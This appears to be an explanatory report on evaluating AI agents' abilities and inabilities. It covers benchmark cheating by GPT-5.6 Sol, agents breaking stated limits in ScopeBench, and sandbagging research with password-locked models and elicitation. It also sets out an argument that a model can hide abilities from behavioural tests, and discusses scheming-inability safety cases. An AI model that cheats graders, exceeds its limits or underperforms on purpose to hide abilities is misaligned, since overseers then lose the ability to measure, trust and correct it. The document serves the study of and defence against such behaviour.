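A model that has memorised a leaked repair can produce that repair, and will probably do so again. But its success is poor evidence that it can repair a new bug, which is what a buyer wants to know. Repeating the test makes the problem worse, because the results don't show whether the model is succeeding from memory or skill, however many times it passes.

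### Success by forbidden means

Some agents satisfy a grader by a route that the evaluator meant to exclude. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, met this problem when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The time horizon depends almost entirely on how these attempts count:

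| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably |

If cheating counts as success, Sol succeeds whenever the grader accepts the result. If it counts as failure, the figure shows how often Sol completes tasks by permitted means when it is free to choose its approach. This may understate what Sol could do within the rules, because it might have solved some tasks legitimately had it not cheated. Leaving out the cheating attempts may also misstate that ability, because the tasks on which Sol cheated are not a random sample. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement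 of Sol's capabilities.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measures the two things separately. It uses 30 computer-security tasks in which the agent can reach the goal only by breaking a stated limit. In one, the agent has an ordinary employee's account on a helpdesk website and must retrieve a code from a support ticket that this account cannot open. The only way is to use an internal page to assign the ticket to itself. One version of the task permits this, and the other tells the agent not to change who owns a ticket. Eight models attempted each task three times without limits and six times with them, for 2,160 runs in all.

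When the limits are in force, an agent can submit the code only by breaking them, so a simple program can prove a violation. The program found 227 violations. But an agent may also break the limits without getting the code, or get the code and not submit it, so a language model read the records of the remaining runs and found 331 more violations. In 46 of these runs, the code appears in what the agent saw, which confirms the violation.

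| Model | Reaches the goal when everything is permitted | Stays within the limits when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.8% | 42.8% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% |

Trinity broke the limits least, perhaps because it rarely got far enough to break them. The two Claude models' scores differ by only ten points for reaching the goal but by more than 35 for staying within the limits, so neither score can replace the other.

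The figures in the last column are probably too low. An expert who did not know the grader's verdicts checked 100 of the runs without a submitted code. He found no violation that the grader had missed, but the grader had wrongly flagged some clean runs, at an estimated rate of 9.5%. For Opus 4.8, the grader flagged 22.7% of the runs without a submitted code. Correcting for false alarms gives

`(0.227 − 0.095) / 0.905 = 14.6%`

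Combined with the violations the program proved, this puts Opus 4.8's adherence at 77.4%. The grader was also a Claude model, but it was not told which model it was grading. It flagged Sonnet 4.6 most often.

Caldwell and colleagues' tasks have no permitted solution, so they put the agent under more pressure than most real work does. They also can't show whether an agent would use permitted means to reach a goal when it could, and multiplying the two columns wouldn't show this either. Testing this requires tasks that have a permitted route and count a run as a success only if the agent stays within the limits. Checking the limits can greatly change the success rate. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that in 27% to 78% of reported successes, the agent reached the right result but broke the rules of procedure.

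### A fixed budget and repeated attempts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, designed a benchmark that avoids several of these problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that he found especially interesting and difficult. All were open in August 2026, so no model could have learned a solution in training. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A checker runs the proof in a separate container with its own copy of the conjecture, which prevents the agent from changing the statement, assuming the result or tampering with the verdict. Neither the agent's container nor the checker's has network access.

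This grader is about as trustworthy as any, but it requires more than finding a proof, because an agent may find a correct argument and be unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI result whose ordinary proof took 18 pages and whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on.

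Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, and the other four resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra again, with larger budgets and varying settings. Across all attempts it resolved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
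| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official score of 3% supports a claim about how often Astra succeeds with one $300 attempt at a conjecture of this kind. The total of five supports a different claim, that Astra can find these five proofs if someone pays for repeated attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run. Repeating attempts makes sense here because the checker can confirm a success, and a failed attempt costs only money.

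The repeats also suggest how reliable Astra is on particular problems. Six successes in six attempts on problem 74 would support a reliability of at least 61% if the attempts had been alike, but the budgets and settings varied, so this figure is only a rough guide. On problem 548, the natural guess is a reliability of one in three, which would mean failing to solve the problem in two out of three official runs.

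Problem 1 shows how much a budget can matter. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated its spending from an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at the $300 limit had really cost between $545 and $572. Another attempt resolved problem 1 before it appeared to reach the limit, but it had cost $405. Once Adamczewski and Bloom knew the true prices, they removed this result from the official score, although the proof was correct. The error may also have slowed Astra in a way they could not undo, because Astra could see its remaining budget, and the display still showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300.

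### From the tested tasks to a broader claim

Even a valid result for one kind of task may not carry over to another. AI agents have beaten human experts at improving models when a program scores every change. But much of AI research consists of deciding what to try and which evidence would settle a question, so this success doesn't show that agents can do research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent had to write a paper on each question, and an author of the original paper graded it as a conference reviewer would.

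The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. For each paper it had six days, $3,000 for the model, more credit for experiments, and full access to the web. It reviewed the literature, fixed faults in its computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in three times in all, to work around a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and noted conclusions that the experiments did not support. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, the result was similar.

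The recorded engineering work supports the claim that the agent can do the engineering, but not the broader claim about research. An evaluator who had looked only at completed experiments would have missed this. The result also depended on the choice of grader. The agents could send their drafts to several AI reviewing tools, one of which recommended accepting early drafts. If that tool had been the grader, the result would have been two successes.

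Conference acceptance can be an unreliable test of an AI's ability to write papers, even when reviewers do not know that an AI wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer could also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 3% chance, a hundred submissions would give a 95% chance of at least one acceptance.

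Their method also has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The sample was only two papers, and some of the team's leading researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The two rejections are therefore good evidence about these projects but much weaker evidence about AI research in general.

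### What outsiders could check

Developers know best how to set up their own models, but they also have an interest in high scores. An outsider can check a score by repeating the test. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, did this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. To check that its setup was sound, it used OpenAI's own harness and reproduced the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This is good reason to believe that OpenAI measured the score correctly, but no reason to believe that the score measures programming ability, since both organisations used the same tasks, including broken ones. An outsider's figure that differs from the developer's does not always replace it, because both may be correct for different harnesses, as with the two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

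METR had more access than an ordinary customer when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to the harness. Records of reasoning can reveal cheating that doesn't show in the final score. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result. It adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR based its overall judgement of Sol partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

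Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. They published the logs for one of their two projects but withheld those for the other because the original paper was still unpublished. Caldwell and colleagues published all 2,160 records, so anyone can dispute a verdict by pointing to a particular action.

A formal proof requires the least trust because anybody can run the checker. In October 2026 OpenAI released over 700 proofs. According to the benchmark web page *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026), these proofs solved many of the benchmark's 68 problems, and by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 in total. Epoch AI lists these outside solutions but does not add them to any model's score. The checker can confirm a proof regardless of who produced it, but it cannot show how many problems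 the model attempted, what each attempt cost or how much people helped. Epoch AI wrote in September that AI companies had disclosed little of this information about their earlier results. Somebody deciding whether to pay for an attempt at the next problem needs it, though a mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true does not.

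## Concluding that an agent cannot reach a goal

A single valid success proves that a working strategy exists, but a failure shows only that one attempt did not work. To conclude that an agent cannot reach a goal, an evaluator has to know something about every strategy open to it, including those that nobody has tried:

`can: ∃σ (σ reaches the goal)`

`cannot: ∀σ (σ does not reach the goal)`

An inability claim is stronger than a report that the agent did not succeed, and it can deny any of the meanings of "can". If a robot doesn't know a safe's combination, an evaluator can prove that it lacks the epistemic ability to open the safe in one try, but not that it lacks the objective ability. Inability claims about language models usually deny instead that the model would find a working strategy and carry it out. In Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a model lacks an ability only if there are no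 background conditions under which it reliably succeeds.

### How much a record of failures rules out

Suppose an agent fails in all of 20 independent runs. An agent with reliability r does this with probability (1 − r)²⁰, which is 5% when

`(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.05, so r = 0.139`

Twenty failures in twenty runs give a one-sided 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the agent's reliability. For longer records with no successes, three divided by the number of runs closely approximates the bound.

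| Failures without a success | Reliability still possible (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | up to 25.9% |
| 20 | up to 13.9% |
| 59 | up to 5.0% |
| 299 | up to 1.0% |
| 3,000 | up to 0.1% |

An agent that succeeds in 13.9% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next 20. The evaluator's 20 failures are thus compatible with an agent that would probably succeed within 20 more attempts. If users can repeat attempts, the evaluator has to run far more of them than the users will. He needs 1,169 failures in a row to show, with the same confidence, that 20 further attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success.

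These figures assume that every run attempts the same task. If the agent instead fails once at each of 20 tasks drawn from a large pool, the bound applies to its average success rate across the pool. The agent could still succeed every time at 13.9% of the tasks in the pool, if none of those were among the 20. The figures also assume an accurate grader. A grader that rejects half of all correct work would double the bound to 27.8%.

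More runs in one setup also don't show what an agent can do in another. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, a handcrafted harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. A thousand failures without the harness would have put the model's reliability in that setup below 0.3%, but an evaluator would have been wrong to conclude that the model could not play the game.

### What makes an inability claim stronger

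In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it exhibit it. A reasonable prompt doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French-English dictionary is not.

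Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a developer if a prompt elicits it but the developer doesn't know that prompt. The same capability may not be hidden from a user who comes across the prompt by chance. Showing that a model lacks a capability is therefore hard, because the evaluator may always have missed a prompt that elicits it.

The evaluator can reduce the risk of wrongly concluding that an agent cannot reach a goal by putting more effort into elicitation, trying different prompts, better tools and larger budgets. With a strict $300 limit, for example, GPT-6 Astra would not have solved the first Erdős problem, because both of its successes cost more. The evaluator can also train the model further on the task. Whether this training reveals an ability or teaches one doesn't matter if the model still fails, but it may be unclear if the score rises.

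When an agent always fails at the whole task, testing it on easier component tasks is more informative. Suppose a job has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the job in 10.7% of runs and has about a one in ten chance of failing 20 runs in a row. An evaluator who saw only those failures might consider the agent hopeless. If he tested the steps separately, he would see that the agent is quite close, and that raising its success rate on each step to 90% would raise its success rate on the whole job to 35%.

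Component tests can also set an upper limit on how often an agent can reach a goal. If every route to the goal includes a certain step, the agent cannot succeed more often than it completes that step. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an *indirect inability argument*, and calls an argument based on evidence from the dangerous action itself a *direct inability argument*. A realistic direct test of whether a model can manipulate people requires human participants, while an indirect test might examine whether the model can plan or work out what other people believe. An indirect argument fails if some route avoids the step. For example, a robot that cannot read a note with a safe's combination on it may still open the safe by asking somebody to read the note aloud.

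An evaluator does not have to try every strategy if they can prove that the agent lacks something it needs. Suppose two lamps are each on or off at random, and a robot must pull the left lever if they match and the right lever if they differ. A robot that can see only one lamp will be right half the time because, as Liu showed, further computation cannot replace missing information. Liu also proved that if a system beats such a limit by more than a change in the tasks could explain, its information or tools must have changed. So if the robot is right 70% of the time over many trials while the lamps remain random, it must be getting information about the hidden lamp, perhaps from a reflection.

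A time limit can support a similar proof. A robot that needs ten seconds per try can test 360 of the 100,000 combinations in an hour. If the combination is random and a wrong try reveals nothing else, the robot's chance of opening the safe is at most 0.36%. This limit holds for every search program, but not if the owner has left the combination in a drawer that the robot can open.

### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

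For open-ended tasks, evaluators seldom have such a proof and have to rely on elicitation. They then need to know whether their methods would have found the ability if the system had it. One worry is that the system is *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on the test. To test elicitation methods, researchers build models that have an ability but don't normally show it, and check how much of it each method recovers.

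Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They could then measure a model's full ability with the password and try to recover that ability without it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in others.

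Some of the ability was harder to recover. When explaining faults in computer code, the models never got back to the level they reached with the password. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below that level, however many demonstrations there were. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers. This recovered most of the ability when the model already got some answers right. In mathematics, one model hardly ever produced a correct solution without the password, so there was little to reward.

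Later experiments used locks that were harder to undo. According to Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Hofstätter and colleagues found in 2025 that prompts could recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions in both kinds of locked model they tested. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models with the harder kind of lock.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared several methods on the same models. They first gave four models an instruction and an incentive to answer badly. These are the scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge:

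| Model | No elicitation | Five worked examples in the prompt | Random noise in the parameters | Light fine-tuning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 33.0% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 56.5% | 57.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 45.9% | 60.1% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 40.7% | 74.5% | 76.8% |

The new method compares the model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it underperforms. It then trains a small correction to the parts whose activity differs most.

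The five worked examples raised Qwen's score by 46 points but lowered Mistral's by nine. An evaluator who tried only this method would have drawn opposite conclusions about the two models. Fine-tuning was more dependable on average, but its results could vary greatly between training runs. With full fine-tuning, Qwen's score averaged 63.6% over five runs, give or take 19 points.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested Mistral models in which training, rather than an instruction, had hidden the ability. Two models locked with a password scored 58% and 51% with five worked examples in the prompt, but only 28% and 18% after full fine-tuning. This is almost the reverse of what Greenblatt and colleagues found. With noise, every model locked by training scored 16% or below. By contrast, according to Mahran, Tice and colleagues found in 2025 that noise raised the scores of all 17 combinations of model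 and test when an instruction caused the underperformance. On one model with a harder lock, no method got above 39%, and an evaluator who didn't know the model's true level could not tell whether that was its limit.

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) tried to undo the locks by changing a model's internal activity while it answered. One change recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%, but failed completely on the hardest type of lock. A different change restored full performance on that type. Tan and colleagues calculated the first change using runs in which the model answered honestly, and an evaluator may not have such runs for a model that never shows the ability.

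A very low score can be evidence that a model knows the right answers. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will get 17 or fewer right less than 5% of the time. A model that scores much lower probably recognises many of the right answers and avoids them. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes an earlier pilot that looked for this effect in small models told to underperform, and found it in none of 12 test conditions. The effect may be easier to find in larger models. In the experiments of Niyigaba and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B was told to underperform and got only 6.5% on a set of school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. Unless many of its answers were unusable, it must have recognised right answers and avoided them. A score close to the guessing level does not provide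 this evidence.

### Finding the sandbaggers and raising their scores

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic situation in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to work out which ones. After 160 person-hours with the models' outputs, various prompts and measurements of internal activity, the evaluators had classified only one model correctly. They had flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two underperformers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

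However, both underperforming models regained their full performance after fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the tested task. Taylor and colleagues confirmed this for one of the models only after the game, because the evaluators had run out of time to train on tasks that involved tools. Training on other tasks did not reliably help when a model underperformed selectively, and training models not to refuse requests recovered none of the hidden abilities.

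The evaluators still misclassified models because honest ones sometimes improved too. One gained ten percentage points on difficult science questions, which looked suspicious. Such errors matter much less when the aim is to establish an inability than when it is to catch a sandbagger, because establishing an inability requires knowing only how high the score goes after training, not why it was lower before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tested tasks to remove any sandbagging, even if they cannot detect it.

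These results may be too optimistic for models that nobody has deliberately locked. Taylor and colleagues warn that an ability hidden by a password may be easier to recover than one a model withholds on its own. They also had only ten models, including five from a practice game, which is too few to estimate how often a method would work.

### Mahran's argument that tests give a floor but no ceiling

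Mahran argues that no amount of testing can show from a model's behaviour alone that it lacks an ability, unless the evaluator assumes the model cooperates. Others had already observed that tests establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds, and usually attributed this to insufficient elicitation. Mahran instead bases his argument on which inputs the evaluator and the model can tell apart.

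His first premise is that an agent's reply depends on an input only through what the agent perceives of it. If two inputs look the same to an agent, it gives the same reply to both. All possible inputs therefore fall into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart, and Mahran calls this division the agent's partition. Written as a formula, with P for perception and E for the step from perception to reply, the behaviour of an agent A is

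`β_A(s) = E_A(P_A(s))`

An agent that cannot draw a distinction therefore cannot hide this from an evaluator who tests for it. Mahran's example uses worked solutions to a problem, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The agent is given a solution and must reply with one that has the same final answer, which is all the evaluator reads. An agent that mistakes every 8 for a 3 gives the same reply to a solution ending in 8 as to an otherwise identical one ending in 3, so it must fail on one of them. An agent that passes on both can tell them apart, and it may also draw distinctions that its passes do not show.

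An agent that replies at random might pass by luck. If it gives the evaluator's first answer with probability λ, it gives the second with probability at most 1 − λ, so it passes both with probability at most λ(1 − λ), which is never more than one quarter. If the evaluator repeats the pair five times, its chance of passing every time is below 0.1%.

The second premise is that the agent being tested, B, draws every distinction that the evaluator A draws, and perhaps more. If two inputs look the same to B, they also look the same to A. B's perception then contains everything needed to work out A's, through some function h:

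`P_A(s) = h(P_B(s))`

B can therefore ignore its extra distinctions and give the same replies as an agent that perceives no more than A does. In the example, an agent that notices flawed reasoning and one that reads only the final answer can give identical replies to all 20 possible solutions, so the evaluator cannot tell from those replies which agent he is testing. More generally, B can in principle reproduce the behaviour of any agent whose distinctions it can also draw. If it does so exactly, no behavioural test distinguishes the two, even if the evaluator is very perceptive.

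To get a ceiling, Mahran needs a further premise, that B is *cooperative* and passes whenever its perception allows it to. A failure then shows that B misses a distinction. Without this premise, B may have been able to draw the distinction but answered wrongly anyway. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* notes that current tests for dangerous capabilities likewise assume that the model is doing its best.

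A better evaluator solves only part of the problem. Suppose a second person joins the first and reads the reasoning but not the final answers. Together they can tell all 20 solutions apart. If an agent now passes on all of them, the evaluators know that it notices flawed reasoning, but if it fails on the flawed solutions, they still don't know whether it missed the flaws or ignored them.

### How far the argument reaches

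Mahran's paper is recent and has a single author, and it presents its predictions about real models as untested. The main proofs are short, and the conclusion follows from the premises. The scope of the result depends on how much the premises and the word "can" cover.

The argument assumes that an agent always gives the same reply to the same input and carries nothing over from earlier tests. Agents with memory meet this condition only if the evaluator counts their whole history as part of the input. Mahran's floor also requires the evaluator to test both members of a pair that the agent confuses, and nobody can test every pair.

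A more serious limitation is that Mahran counts copying as perception. A language model that can repeat any prompt word for word therefore draws every distinction between prompts, even if it understands none of them. The second premise is then trivially true, and an evaluator learns very little from the floor about what the model can do. Mahran accepts this and says that drawing a distinction is necessary for competence but not sufficient.

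B "can" imitate a weaker agent only in the sense that some rule, which B may be unable to compute, would turn its perceptions into the right replies. In the same sense, a model that can copy a chess position can reproduce a grandmaster's move. This is objective ability, but in practice the evaluator worries about whether the model would find the imitation and keep it up throughout the test. Mahran's theorem shows that perfect concealment is possible, but not how likely it is.

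The theorem also covers only the behaviour of an unchanged model. Fine-tuning or adding noise produces a different model, so it may expose an ability that no test of the original could. Evaluators may have evidence that the model does not control, such as a system log it cannot write to. Mahran proves that if an evaluator checks several sources for consistency, a model that controls one of them can mislead the evaluator only about differences that none of the other sources reveal.

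This leaves room for a practical inability claim, which says that an agent is very unlikely to reach the goal under the conditions that matter. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is hiding an ability, and his elicitation methods would expose nine out of ten such models. If they find nothing, his suspicion should fall to 1.1%:

`(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.011`

If the methods expose only half of such models, it falls to 5.3%. These figures only illustrate the reasoning, because nobody knows the true rate for models that hide an ability without having been built to do so. But a failure after thorough elicitation is stronger evidence than a failure at the first prompt, and a developer can make a reasonable decision without certainty.

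Before concluding that an agent cannot reach a goal, an evaluator should make at least as much effort to get it there as the agent's likely users could. If those users can only send prompts, the evaluator can try many more prompts than they would. If somebody might steal the model's parameters, the evaluator also has to train the model on the task, since a thief could.

This case for claims of practical inability is strongest when people can demonstrate the task, because fine-tuning on good examples has often been the most effective elicitation method. It is much weaker for abilities that no human has. Good demonstrations of these may not exist, and reinforcement learning may fail because the model never produces a success to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues point out this problem, which seems to me the most serious objection to relying on elicitation for very capable models.

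### Inability claims in safety cases and model cards

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that relies on an indirect inability argument:

`severe harm → stealth ∧ situational awareness`

`¬stealth ∨ ¬situational awareness`

The first premise is that a model secretly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it matched the best humans at acting unnoticed and had a basic understanding of its own situation. The second is that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities, a claim Google DeepMind supports with tests on substitute tasks. If both are true, Gemini cannot cause severe harm in this way.

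*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the argument's clarity but found cases that count against its first premise. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders and lost over $460 million within 45 minutes. Both cases required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth. A model that is bad at hiding might therefore still cause severe harm.

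The reviewers also could not determine which agent the claim was about. Google DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on the same safety case, lists as an unresolved objection that tools, memory and accumulated context might add stealth capabilities that the tested model lacked. The paper relies mainly on control instead of inability. Control means safeguards that should prevent harm even if the model can cause it. Many of the listed objections would defeat an argument based only on inability but would weaken an argument from control less.

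The wording of a claim determines how much evidence it needs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and pairs it with evidence that the system refuses harmful requests in the tested scenarios. That evidence is much too weak, because refusals show what the system tends to do, and a little further training can remove them. Another sample claim is that the system could cause serious harm, but restrictions prevent this and nobody will remove them or steal the model's parameters. Evidence about security can support this claim without establishing what the model can do.

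Developers may write in the documents they publish with a new model that it did not reach a danger threshold, or that they cannot rule out that it did. Both statements can be true of the same results. Suppose the threshold is 10% reliability on a dangerous task, and the model fails all 20 runs. It did not reach the threshold in the test, but its reliability could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence, so the developer cannot rule out that it is above the threshold. After 29 failures with no successes, the upper bound falls below 10%, and the developer can rule out reliability above the threshold for the tested setup, if the model was trying.

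The choice between these wordings matters most when the evidence is poor. Weak testing leads to fewer safeguards if a developer adds them only after a model has demonstrably reached the threshold. It leads to more if the developer adds them whenever it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, which gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly.

A claim that an agent cannot reach a goal should also state when it stops being valid. According to the outside reviewers, Google DeepMind assumes in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the corresponding danger level either. The reviewers object that developers are deliberately improving some of the relevant abilities, such as situational awareness, because these abilities make products more useful. They want the safety case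 to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

A claim that others can check might read: "With these tools, a budget of $300 per attempt and fine-tuning on 16 correct solutions, this model succeeded in none of 299 runs. If it was trying, its reliability on this task is below 1%, with 95% confidence. We will repeat the test when the model or its tools change."

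## What an agent's own forecast of success is worth

Tests cost time and money, but an agent will say at once whether it can do a task. Its answer helps an evaluator only if it adds to what he already knows. Suppose he knows that an agent succeeds at half of all tasks of a certain kind. Beforehand, it says "I can do this" about 90% of the tasks at which it goes on to succeed, but also about 60% of those at which it fails. A yes then raises the probability of success from 50% to 60%:

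`(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6`

If an agent succeeds at half its tasks, a forecast of "no" can lower the estimated chance of success from 50% to 20%. If the agent says yes to every task, it is right half the time, but its answer doesn't change the estimate.

The agent may know things the evaluator doesn't, such as what its files contain or which approaches it has already tried. The evaluator may know the agent's record on similar tasks, or the hidden tests its work has to pass. The value of the agent's judgment also depends on when the agent makes it. Before an attempt, the agent is predicting whether it will find a strategy. During the attempt, it can revise its forecast based on its partial work. If it says afterwards that it succeeded, it is reporting on the past, and others can compare its report with the logs.

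### Knowing that one can, knowing that one cannot, and knowing neither

Robert Moore's theory of knowledge and action assumes that an agent can perform any action it can identify. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer (1993), in *A Logic of Capabilities*, object that a runner would then be able to win the Olympic 100 metres just because he knows what running fastest is and knows that the fastest runner wins. They add a separate condition for being able to perform an action, and define two kinds of knowledge:

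`Can_i(α, φ) = K_i([do_i(α)]φ ∧ A_i α)`

`Cannot_i(α, φ) = K_i(¬[do_i(α)]φ ∨ ¬A_i α)`

K_i means "agent i knows that", [do_i(α)]φ means φ will be true after i performs action α, and A_i α means i can perform α. Can therefore means the agent knows it can achieve φ by doing α. Cannot means the agent knows it can't, either because α doesn't lead to φ or because the agent is unable to perform α.

For a given goal, an agent's possible actions fall into three groups: those it knows will work, those it knows won't, and those it is unsure about. If a robot has a working arm and knows that a safe's combination is 34125, it knows that it can open the safe by dialing 34125 but not by dialing 34126. A robot that doesn't know the combination is unsure about both numbers. A robot that knows its arm is broken knows that it can't open the safe with any number.

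An agent that doesn't know it can reach a goal may not know that it can't either. A yes-or-no question forces an unsure agent to claim more than it knows, so evaluators usually ask for a probability.

In this logic, whatever an agent knows is true, so "I know that I can" would prove that the agent can achieve the goal if the evaluator could be certain that the agent knew it. But a language model's statement expresses a belief at best. *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes* (Klassen, 2021) defines knowing how in terms of beliefs that observations can overturn. For example, a robot may believe that it has picked up a cup, sense that its hand is empty, and conclude that its grip failed. Such an agent can change its mind about what it knows how to do.

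### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is *calibrated* if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it forecasts an 80% chance of success, and likewise for every other forecast. It *discriminates* if it gives higher forecasts to tasks it will succeed at than to tasks it will fail. The Brier score reflects both and is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better.

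An agent that forecasts 80% on every task and succeeds on half has a Brier score of

`0.5 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.34`

An agent that always forecasts a 50% chance of success and succeeds half the time has a Brier score of 0.25. It is calibrated, but its forecasts give no reason to accept one task over another. A common measure of discrimination, or how well forecasts separate successes from failures, is the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

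| Forecasts by an agent that succeeds on half of its tasks | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 50% on every task | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% before each success, 80% before each failure | 0.325 | 1 |
| 90% on half the tasks and 10% on the others, calibrated | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The agent in the third row is badly overconfident, but an owner who knows how it forecasts could avoid every failure by accepting only the tasks it rates at 90%.

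The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true probability of success is p and the agent forecasts c, its expected score is

`p(1 − p) + (c − p)²`

The agent's forecast does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when the agent forecasts p. For the agent that always forecasts 80%, the terms are 0.25 and 0.09.

### Forecasts before the attempt

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. They also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question before proposing one. These models predicted well, and their skill partly generalized to other kinds of task, but they were poorly calibrated on new tasks.

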